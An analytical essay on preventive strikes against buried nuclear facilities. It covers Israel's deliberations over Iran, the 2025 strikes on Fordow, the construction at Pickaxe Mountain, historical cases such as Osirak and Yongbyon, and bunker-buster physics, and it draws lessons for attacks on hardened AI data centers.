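In November 2010 the inner group of eight ministers met the military and intelligence chiefs at a Mossad building near Tel Aviv. Barak thought he could get a majority if the generals certified the plan. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, said the plan had not yet "crossed the threshold of operational capability". Barak considered this assessment professionally wrong.

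A year later a new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, had approved the plan, but four of the eight ministers still opposed an attack. They included Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, whom Barak blamed in the recordings. Another opponent, Dan Meridor, had warned that an attack might make Iran try harder for a bomb and give it the excuse of self-defense.

The third obstacle was a joint exercise with thousands of American troops, planned for April 2012, to practice defending Israel against Iranian missiles. Barak had it postponed to October, which left Israel until about mid-September to attack before the troops arrived, but Israel did not attack. By then the American election was close, and Barak said in 2017 that the prospect of a nuclear deal also threatened the international legitimacy of a strike.

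He had always listed three conditions for an attack: the ability to strike, international legitimacy, and a pressing need to act before it was too late. As Iran approached the zone of immunity, the need to act became more pressing, but an attack became no more legitimate. Israel's ability to strike also steadily weakened, so an attack was becoming less worthwhile as the time left to carry it out ran short.

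### From the 2015 agreement to the attacks of June 2025

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its program in return for sanctions relief. It gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, admitted more intrusive inspections, and promised not to enrich at Fordow, its plant under a mountain near Qom, for 15 years. Critics objected that the limits were too weak and would expire too soon. Barak called it a bad deal but thought abandoning it would be a mistake, because Iran could then claim some legitimacy if it later broke out.

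The 2015 nuclear agreement restricted what Iran did inside the mountain at Fordow but let it keep the tunnels, so Iran had a fortified plant ready to use when the agreement collapsed. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow again by November 2019. In 2021 it began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. Negotiators who try to limit what runs in a buried data center would face the same problem, because the fortified site would remain if the deal ended.

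Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025. American bombers joined nine days later and dropped 14 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and on Natanz, Iran's largest known enrichment site. Cruise missiles hit tunnel entrances at a third site, Isfahan. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants whose locations inspectors knew, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

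Netanyahu said Iran had taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, or even a few months. American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building one. Netanyahu's public case rested on what Iran was doing with its uranium, so it was closer to Washington's 2012 criterion than to Barak's.

The bombing began on June 13, 2025, the day the IAEA planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant the day before, and diplomats believe it is in the tunnels there. The timing is probably a coincidence, because a campaign of that size takes months to prepare, though it does look like a response to a closing window. The bombing severely disrupted inspections. As of November 13, 2026, Reuters reported, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA did not know exactly where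 the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

A second war began on February 28, 2026, with joint American and Israeli strikes that killed Khamenei and many other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). In 2012, Washington had been watching for an order from Khamenei to build a bomb. The war also brought new attacks on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), but its opening targets suggest aims well beyond those facilities.

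### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is a tunnel complex under granite about 2 kilometers south of Natanz. It exists because an explosion in 2020, widely attributed to Israel, wrecked an above-ground workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. The head of Iran's nuclear program, Ali Akbar Salehi, then announced that Iran was building an underground replacement nearby. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes heavy excavation until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then the busiest months in the site's history.

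Neither Israel nor the United States struck Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025. Ben-Yishai (2026), in the Israeli opinion piece *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain*, explains that the tunnels were empty or nearly so and that nobody had established what they were for. The risk of a strike on any empty underground site should rise when its owner starts moving equipment in.

That may have happened within months. Over the summer of 2025, Iran fenced the site and strengthened its entrances. Israeli intelligence reportedly told Washington that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into the tunnels that fall. Israel wanted the Americans to take the site seriously, so its claim needs independent support. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute it. Radar and optical images showed new concrete, paved roads and the removal of excavated rock, which suggested that workers had moved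 from digging to fitting out the interior. CSIS doubted that the plant was ready to enrich uranium.

On June 17, 2026, the two governments agreed on a memorandum meant to end the war. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran also promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program", but construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued at a high rate. It is debatable whether this broke the promise, because Iran could argue that pouring concrete at a site with no declared nuclear material is not part of a nuclear program. Since the memorandum did not clearly stop the hardening, the United States had less time left to strike as the talks went on. A pause meant to reassure a rival should explicitly cover construction.

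Trump began threatening Pickaxe Mountain in July. On July 13 he told a radio host that the United States would "probably give Pickaxe a shot relatively soon" (The News International, 2026, *Trump says the US could strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain ‘relatively soon’*), and eight days later he said the US would be hitting the area "very heavily". In October he ruled out sending troops into Iran, which would have been another way into the tunnels, but he did not rule out a strike on the mountain (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Trump rules out US troops in Iran*). On November 2 he said that an attack would be no "big deal" and could be over "in an hour" (Cook, 2026, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*). Six days later he called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress in talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

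Trump's last known statement about the site was on Thanksgiving, November 26, when he said that the United States would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if it resumed its attacks, but that it had not seen "any real activity" there lately (Cook (2026), *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). On December 1 he said that he no longer needed an agreement with Iran (Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026)). As of December 7, ABC News reported that talks had stalled, the American blockade of Iran's ports continued, and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though the intense fighting of the spring had not resumed.

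The restraint has two very different explanations. One is that Washington believes it can wait, because the site seems quiet, nobody has proved that it is enriching uranium, and American aircraft can come back if that changes. Ben-Yishai writes that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, restocked bunker-busting bombs, and planning accurate to within meters.

The other explanation is that the site is already immune, or nearly so. CSIS doubts that even the heaviest conventional American bombs would destroy it, and thinks the Pentagon might prefer to use cruise missiles to collapse the entrances, which Iran could dig out again. The closing-window model predicts restraint under either explanation, so restraint alone does not show which one Washington believes. Trump's talk of an hour's work suggests the first, but a president would be unlikely to admit publicly that the site was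 immune.

### How well the argument held up

Barak was right that Israel would lose the ability to destroy Iran's deepest plant by itself. When Israel attacked, it needed American bombers to do serious damage at Fordow. He also correctly predicted that Iran would keep adding sites, protection and hidden elements. He was right, too, that no president could promise to act later. The United States eventually attacked, but 13 years after the conversation about the bully and under a different president.

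Ehud Barak's dates were badly wrong. In November 2011 he expected the window for attacking Iran's nuclear sites to close within nine months, but it was still at least partly open in June 2025. Part of the reason is that he treated the limits of Israel's ability to strike as if they applied to every country. American bombs and planning also improved, and in October 2024 Israeli aircraft destroyed much of Iran's best air defense. The 2015 agreement stopped enrichment at Fordow for several years, which reduced the need to attack it. Even deep plants still needed doors and ventilation, and the American bombers aimed at Fordow's ventilation shafts.

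The record counts more heavily against Barak's first premise. Fordow was beyond Israel's reach for more than a decade, and Iran did not build a bomb in that time. Perhaps its leaders had never been waiting only for safety. But Iran was never safe from the United States, so a defender of Barak could argue that the conditions for his prediction were never met. The evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, and no one could have settled it in 2012 either.

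Burying the sites probably helped delay an Israeli attack. Ministers who opposed Barak could argue that setting the program back nine months was not worth a war, and the setback would be that short largely because Iran had spread out and fortified its program. This is the calming effect of hardening that Frelinger and Mueller describe. But the same tunnels also gave Barak his most urgent reason to attack. His side lost only narrowly, to opponents who had help from a skeptical chief of staff and an ally that discouraged an attack, so Iran's digging could easily have led to war.

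There is less evidence that burying the sites prompted the attacks that did happen. The 2025 strikes came long after Barak's deadline, and Netanyahu justified them mainly by Iran's uranium and weapons work. American threats against Pickaxe Mountain grew after reports that centrifuges were being moved in, as one would expect from the model, but no strike was known to have followed by early December 2026.

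Burial led attackers to target ventilation shafts at Fordow and tunnel entrances at Isfahan, because they could not easily reach the halls below. The killing of Iran's leaders and the blockade of its ports were not necessarily substitutes for striking the buried sites, since leaders and ports would have been likely targets in a general war anyway.

The 13 years matter as much as the outcome because they gave Israel and the United States time to negotiate, develop better weapons, change governments and learn that the first deadline was wrong. If AI research sped up as much as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival that misjudged its deadline might have only months to discover the mistake.

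Attacks have also led Iran to bury and reinforce more of its facilities. The explosion at Natanz led it to build the Pickaxe Mountain site, and the bombing of June 2025 led it to strengthen the entrances there. In December 2025 work became visible at another mountain site, near Behjatabad, exactly halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. By late November 2026 it had at least four active tunnel entrances. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programs, said publicly that it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the entrances looked more like those of a missile base. If he is right, Iran may be protecting weapons it could use to retaliate, which is the kind of hardening Schelling thought an enemy should welcome.

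## Which nuclear facilities were attacked, hardened or exposed

Iran is one program with two unusually determined enemies, so it is a poor guide to how often protection prevents or provokes an attack. Governments have bombed other countries' nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it, since the Second World War. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which the target did not yet have nuclear weapons, and looked for what the cases had in common.

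By their definition, an attack is force that a government authorizes against facilities linked to a weapons program to delay a bomb. They also counted cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but decided against it. These are harder to find because the evidence is in secret files and in the memories of people with reputations to protect. For example, a list based only on the account of McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, would have left out China. Bundy claimed in 1988 that White House discussions of attacking China's nuclear program had been only talk. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to show that officials had begun planning for possible air attacks, and that Bundy had led the effort against the program.

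### What predicted an attack

Most attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars already under way. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes more than a dozen since 1941, including Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy water plant that supplied Germany, Iranian and Iraqi strikes on each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. Some governments planned attacks but did not carry them out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

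States were much more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they had fought before. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to FORRT's replication record, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. Because the rerun used the same data and code, it checks only the arithmetic. The 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is probably real but could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

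Authoritarian states were also more likely targets. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India had also considered building a bomb or built one. Leaders tend to expect dictators to be reckless with nuclear weapons, a fear that Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) consider overblown in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They also pointed out that Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, which made an Israeli attack less likely. But the two countries fired on each other directly in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

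Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own case histories, in which he writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. Perhaps the consequences matter mainly at the last step. A government that has ordered attack plans is already frightened enough to accept considerable danger, and it weighs the consequences again before it sends the aircraft. There have been too few strikes to learn much about that last decision from statistics.

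Fuhrmann's account of the analysis includes no measure of burial, armor or air defense. The nearest substitute is the number of facilities a country has, a rough measure of dispersal. By that measure, a country with six plants in the open is better protected than one with a single plant inside a mountain. He also notes that many of the factors related to an attack's downsides or chance of success were statistically insignificant. The study is therefore good evidence that fear drives attacks, but almost no evidence about whether hardening prevents them. Individual cases are more useful for answering that second question.

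### Six sites compared

| Site | Protection | What the potential attacker knew | What it feared in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Above ground, with some air defense | Location, design and supplier | Condemnation | Israel destroyed it |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Above ground, disguised | Location and purpose | War with Syria | Israel destroyed it |
| China's plants, 1963–64 | Above ground, remote and secret | Several locations, but not how China would make its bomb | Political isolation, a wider war | The United States held back |
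| Yongbyon, North Korea, 1994 | Above ground | Location, layout and recent activity | War in Korea | The United States negotiated |
| Krasnoyarsk-26, Soviet Union, from 1958 | Deep inside a mountain | Location, but little about the interior | Nuclear retaliation | Nobody attacked |
| Project 816, China, 1967–84 | Inside a mountain, never finished | Possibly nothing | War with a nuclear-armed China | Nobody attacked |

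Israel knew Osirak well because Iraq had bought the reactor openly from France, and French technicians worked at the site. Israel tried sabotage first. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse in April 1979, damaging reactor cores that were about to go to Iraq, and may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. Iranian jets did minor damage to the reactor in September 1980. Iraq then reportedly raised earth banks around it and added antiaircraft defenses, but on June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in under two minutes.

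Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little in response. Talbot recounts in *Israel's Begin Doctrine* that Israel faced condemnation and short-lived sanctions. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had thought an Iraqi bomb would be far worse, and said after the raid that it would have meant "another Holocaust".

Begin's government also had a deadline unrelated to the reactor's hardening. It argued that bombing an operating reactor could spread fallout over Baghdad, so the raid had to come before startup. A physicist who visited the ruins in 1982 disputed this. But if Israeli ministers believed it, they had limited time to attack, and they did so before the reactor started operating.

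Syria relied on secrecy to protect its al-Kibar reactor, which it built in its eastern desert with North Korean help. It disguised the building and apparently left it without air defenses, which would have drawn attention to it. This worked until Israel obtained photographs of the interior. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert then asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush thought the Air Force could destroy it easily, but he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007 and kept quiet about it, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed what was left.

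The American and Israeli governments considered the same unprotected building in the same months and made opposite decisions about whether to attack it, so its vulnerability can't explain the difference. Israel had fought several wars with Syria and would have been the most likely target of a Syrian bomb.

### China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran his arms control agency, recalled him musing that an "anonymous airplane" could take out China's facilities, since "they've only got a couple". Officials considered air strikes, a raid by commandos from Taiwan, and even tactical nuclear weapons. They also hoped to act jointly with the Soviet Union, but Premier Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested.

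The Americans knew less than Kennedy's remark implied. Spy planes and satellites had found several sites, but analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had, and thought they had found a suitable reactor at Baotou. They also knew about a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou but did not believe it could supply a test in time. When China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964, the debris showed that it contained enriched uranium, which had come from Lanzhou. A strike aimed at plutonium production might therefore have missed the plant that supplied the bomb.

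By then Washington had decided against attacking. A State Department study of April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be important enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". Its author also warned that a strike could miss important facilities and that China would continue its nuclear program anyway. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, thinks the study may have been influential. Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation. Bundy still liked the idea of attacking and wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

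The political scientist Rachel Whitlark gives more weight to the presidents themselves. In her account, which Carnegie Endowment (2018) reviewed, Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and kept military options against China open, while Johnson was less worried and dropped them. China's plants were about equally exposed under both presidents. Secrecy and distance helped China by making American officials doubt that they could find everything, but a president as frightened as Kennedy might have been willing to attack despite that doubt.

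American officials had much better information about Yongbyon. International inspectors had been inside and had noticed irregularities in North Korea's accounts of its plutonium. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor, and the rods could have yielded plutonium for several bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry had a plan to destroy the site and was confident it would work without spreading radiation. He later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

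An American strike on North Korea's reactor risked starting a war. North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war could cause some 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. General Gary Luck warned that if the United States did to North Korea what Israel had done at Osirak, "they will be coming south". Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and by October the two governments had signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the reactor.

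Yongbyon was exposed, but North Korea's threat to Seoul protected it. Because North Korea could deter an attack by punishment, it had less need to deter one by denial. In a data set that recorded only a building's depth and whether anyone bombed it, Yongbyon would look like evidence that exposed sites are safe.

### Two mountains that nobody bombed

In 1950, when the United States could still have hoped to win a nuclear war, Stalin's government ordered the complex at Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed city in Siberia. Builders cut halls for three plutonium reactors into granite beside the Yenisei River, more than 200 meters below the surface. The first reactor started up in 1958, and the last ran until 2010. American intelligence had located the site by the early 1960s but could see little of what went on inside.

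The granite probably doesn't explain why the United States never attacked the underground reactors, since it also didn't attack the ground-level reactors near Chelyabinsk and Tomsk where the Soviet Union made plutonium. Some Americans did call for preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1950s. But by the time the first underground reactor was running, Soviet bombers could already reach American cities and long-range missiles were about to follow. The threat of retaliation protected both the buried reactors and the exposed ones.

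China began digging Project 816 near Chongqing in 1967, as part of Mao's program to move vital industry inland, out of reach of American and Soviet attack. Tens of thousands of soldiers cut about 20 kilometers of tunnels for a plutonium reactor. The government stopped work in 1984 with most of the excavation done but no reactor running, and kept the site secret until 2002. It is unclear whether either superpower knew what the site was for.

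Moscow seriously considered attacking China during the border fighting of 1969. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Project 816 was then an unfinished tunnel and not yet worth bombing. The important targets, at Lanzhou and Jiuquan, were above ground, but the Soviet Union did not attack them either. China already had a few nuclear weapons and an army large enough to make any war very long, and Washington had signaled that it would disapprove of a strike.

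In both countries, then, the exposed plants survived as well as the buried ones. The tunnels might still have mattered if war had come, and they may have made leaders in Moscow and Beijing calmer during crises. But no attacker is known to have wanted to strike either mountain and given up because of the rock.

### Whether bombing Osirak slowed Iraq

How much hardening helps an owner, and how much it should alarm a rival, depends on what a strike would have achieved without it. Osirak is the most debated case.

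Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and those who call the raid a success credit it for that. Reiter doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq one. An atomic bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, even in a very sophisticated design. Estimates of what Osirak could have made in a year were about 1 kilogram (the CIA), 2 (the Iraqis), 4 (the French) and 8 (the Israelis). Iraq would have needed about eight months to make enough by the Israeli figure and five years by the American one, if nobody had noticed and intervened. Somebody probably would have noticed, because making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool, in front of French technicians. France could then have cut off the fuel.

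According to figures Reiter cites, Iraq's nuclear program grew from about 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid on Osirak to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a secret bomb. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, hide heat from reconnaissance, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion so the rest of the structure could be repaired quickly. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work continued elsewhere. The raid created the "false sense of security" that the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns strikes can create.

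Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the ablest defender of the raid, replies that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder, and that this is why Iraq had no bomb by 1991. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of both arguments. She concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before and pushed it onto a slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years after the raid Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

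Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what happened before the raid on Osirak. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, and thinks the claim that the program began only after the attack is probably overstated. His source for the order is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggeration, so Braut-Hegghammer's account may be safer to rely on here. Reiter's argument also has a gap, because Iraq might have started a secret program even if inspections at Osirak had worked as well as he expects. He grants this but thinks the program would have started later.

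Fuhrmann and Kreps take a position between those who praise Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq and those who criticize it. Some past attacks hindered the target's nuclear program, partly by scaring off suppliers. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's program after 1981. Across 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, peacetime strikes caused modest delays, and wartime strikes achieved less because attackers often missed or did not know where to aim. Dispersal helped protect Iraq's program in 1991. The United States flew a far larger bombing campaign than Israel had, but some facilities escaped because American planners didn't know they existed.

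Much of the raid's reputation for success depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen. Jafar expected centrifuges to produce enough uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq did not get that far because it lost the war that followed the invasion and had to admit inspectors with wide powers. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* cites the raid as an example of what political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful strike leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. The strike on Al-Kibar is a counterexample. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, probably because it had depended on North Korea for the technology and had few experts of its own.

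### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Writing in 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. The attacks on Iran raise the number of strikes without adding to the variety of attackers. With so few cases, a single prime minister's decision can change the pattern.

A larger sample would still mislead, because governments that expect an attack are more likely to bury their programs. Suppose that 100 countries have nuclear programs, 20 of them have an enemy seriously considering an attack, and burial halves the risk for everyone. A threatened program has a 40% chance of being bombed if it is exposed and 20% if it is buried, while an unthreatened program has a 2% chance if exposed and 1% if buried. Fifteen of the threatened countries bury their programs, and so do five of the others. On average, enemies will bomb about 3 of the 20 buried programs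 (15%) and 3.5 of the 80 exposed ones (about 4%). Anyone comparing those rates would conclude that burial more than triples the risk, although it halves the risk in this example.

The bias can also make burial look more effective than it is. Digging out a mountain for a reactor takes money, engineers and a strong state, and strong states can usually retaliate. Unlike Iraq and Syria, the Soviet Union and China had nuclear weapons while their tunnels were in use or under construction, and those weapons alone may have deterred attacks. Powerful friends can also deter an attack. In 1963 American officials had to consider what Moscow would do for China despite the Sino-Soviet quarrel, and in 1994 they needed the cooperation of South Korea, which would have suffered most from a war.

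Archives preserve evidence of the dangers of hardening better than its benefits. If officers decide that they can't destroy what is inside a mountain and never send their government a proposal, historians will find no record that an attack was seriously considered. If hardening instead alarms the officers into urging an early strike, they will write memos. The record is also incomplete because Israel hit Osirak and al-Kibar before their owners had time to dig, so nobody can tell whether Iraq or Syria would have gone on to protect a working reactor.

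A better test would compare similar sites facing the same enemy at the same time. The Soviet and Chinese plants nearly fit that description, and none of them was attacked, whether buried or exposed. They therefore can't show how burial affects the risk of attack once an enemy is close to striking. Fordow is more informative on that point, but it is a single site.

### What carries over to AI projects

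The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, fall outside Fuhrmann and Kreps's data because both have nuclear weapons. The closest precedents are the American calls to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s and the Soviet threat to China in 1969, neither of which led to an attack. These precedents give some reassurance about missile strikes on data centers in either country, but little evidence about covert sabotage, which Israel used against Iraq's reactor parts two years before it sent aircraft. They also offer no reassurance to smaller countries without nuclear weapons of their own, such as the United Arab Emirates.

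States' fear of a rival's nuclear program explains more of the record of attacks than the exposure of its facilities does. An AI project owner's history with the rival, and what the rival thinks the project is for, may likewise matter more than physical hardening. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, so they meet the condition that best predicted attacks on nuclear programs, though that war ended more than 70 years ago. In 1964 the State Department argued that a Chinese bomb would not change enough to justify a strike. Fearon makes a similar argument about superintelligence, and a government that rejected it would have less reason to show the restraint that Johnson's did.

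An AI developer that lost its main cluster would probably respond as Iraq did after the raid, by spreading its work over smaller, hidden sites. It could move faster than Iraq if copies of its models survived, since Iraq had to learn uranium enrichment almost from scratch. But if its country imports chips, the suppliers might be as unwilling to help as France was after 1981. Inspection is a weaker safeguard for AI. The system at Osirak had faults, but it included accountants, cameras and a supplier that could stop the fuel, and training clusters have no equivalent.

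The buried reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26 show that a large cluster could go underground, which Hendrycks and Khoja doubt because of the heat. Each reactor gave off well over a gigawatt at full power, and engineers carried the heat away with river water. But the first reactor took eight years from Stalin's order, and China's Project 816 was still unfinished after 17. In the meantime, China built another plutonium plant above ground in Sichuan.

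The Norwegian heavy water plant, the first nuclear target, was physically protected by accident, because its crucial equipment stood in the basement of a massive concrete building. In November 1943 American aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the site without destroying that equipment, though damage elsewhere halted production. Nine months earlier, a handful of Norwegian commandos had crawled in through a cable duct and wrecked the equipment with explosives they carried in. After the bombing, the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

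## Bunker-busting bombs and deeper burial

After the Second World War, governments that feared air attack buried important facilities, and the United States built heavier bombs to reach them.

### From howitzer barrels to the GBU-57

Early in the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft could not destroy Iraq's deepest command bunkers with their standard 2,000-pound penetrating bombs. Within weeks, engineers built a longer, heavier bomb, the laser-guided GBU-28, which weighed almost 5,000 pounds. To save time, they made its casing from surplus Army howitzer barrels. American aircraft dropped two on a bunker north of Baghdad on the last night of the war. One missed and the other broke through. In tests, the bomb had penetrated about 6 meters of concrete or 30 meters of earth, so a bunker's protection depended on the material above it as well as the thickness of that material.

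In early 1996 American officials accused Libya of building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant inside a mountain near Tarhuna, southeast of Tripoli. Libya said the tunnels belonged to an irrigation project. Defense Secretary William Perry refused to rule out force. Another Pentagon official, Harold Smith, then told reporters that no conventional American weapon could destroy the plant, but that the B61-11, a nuclear bomb about to enter service, could. The Pentagon disowned the implied nuclear threat within weeks. Construction appears to have stopped later in the decade, though Libya was also under UN sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the threats contributed. Libya renounced chemical weapons in 2003.

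After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration studied a stronger weapon, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, with the caves of Afghanistan in mind. Scientists found no way to get it deep enough to contain the blast and fallout, according to NPR's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025). Congress resisted paying for it, and the administration dropped its request in October 2005.

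FPRI's *Why We Should Be Developing Nuclear Earth Penetrators* (2011) argued that nuclear bombs able to destroy buried bunkers would be stabilizing. In 1991 the United States had deterred Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons partly by threatening to remove him and his party's leaders from power. The essay predicted that such threats would work less well against states with nuclear weapons and mobile missiles, but that a penetrating bomb would at least keep their leaders afraid for their own safety. However, a bomb that can reach a leader's bunker can also reach the post from which he would order retaliation, and by Schelling's reasoning that gives him a motive to launch early in a crisis.

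The conventional alternative was the GBU-57, or Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb of which about 5,000 pounds are the explosive warhead. Only the B-2 stealth bomber can deliver it in combat. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran’s Fordow Nuclear Facility* describes it as a deterrent, meant to discourage states from relying on deeply buried sites. It did not discourage Iran, which was building Fordow while the United States tested the bomb. Iran then began the newer tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain nine years after the Air Force received its first GBU-57s. The bomb may have discouraged other governments, but there would be no record of tunnels they didn't dig.

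### Why depth and rock favor the digger

How deep the GBU-57 can penetrate before it explodes depends on the type of ground. NPR applied a standard equation from a 2005 National Academies study of earth penetrators and got 80 meters in silty clay but only 7.9 meters in medium-strength rock. Press accounts usually give a figure of about 60 meters, which is misleading without the type of ground.

How deep a bomb penetrates depends on its nose shape, weight, diameter and speed, and on the ground it hits. Under the usual published equation, a bomb of the same width, shape and speed has to be about 2.7 times as heavy to go twice as deep. For the GBU-57, that would mean some 80,000 pounds, more than the combined weight of the two bombs a B-2 can carry. A higher impact speed would also increase the depth, but only until the impact broke the casing.

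Digging deeper is easier than building a bomb that penetrates deeper, because tunnels into a mountain run mostly sideways. If the slope rises at 30 degrees, another 100 meters of level tunnel adds about 58 meters of rock overhead. The owner pays for the extra tunnel once, while the attacker may have to design a new bomb and perhaps a new aircraft to carry it.

Raymond Jeanloz, who co-wrote the National Academies study, told NPR that one of its major conclusions was that "it's cheaper and easier for someone to dig deeper" than to penetrate the extra depth. Fractures and gaps in the rock can also deflect a bomb or disperse its blast, and shock waves weaken quickly as they spread.

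An attacker also has to know what is under the mountain. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had visited Fordow, yet in June 2025 he suggested there might be further facilities up to half a mile down.

The digger's advantage is limited by the height of the mountain and by the longer cables and air ducts that longer tunnels need. It also applies only to attacks that must reach a hall through the rock, and an attacker usually has other ways to stop the work inside.

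### What the bombs did at Fordow

Fordow lies under at least 80 meters of rock, more than the GBU-57 could penetrate even by the generous estimate. Israel's GBU-28s could not reach it either. American planners therefore targeted two of the site's existing ventilation shafts. On June 22, 2025, B-2s dropped six bombs on each shaft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘15 Years of Incredible Work’*. The first bomb was meant to break the shaft's concrete cover and the next four to go down it, with a sixth in case one failed. The planners expected most of the damage to come from the pressure wave underground.

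The raid took exceptional resources. *Trump's Threat To Strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain Bunker's "Front Door"* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that it involved 125 aircraft, including seven B-2s. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the operation as the result of 15 years of work, according to the U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*. Even so, the crews could not be sure of the result. In *B-2 Pilots Tell the Story of Operation Midnight Hammer* (Gordon, 2026), two pilots describe watching for the explosion and praying that their bombs were not duds.

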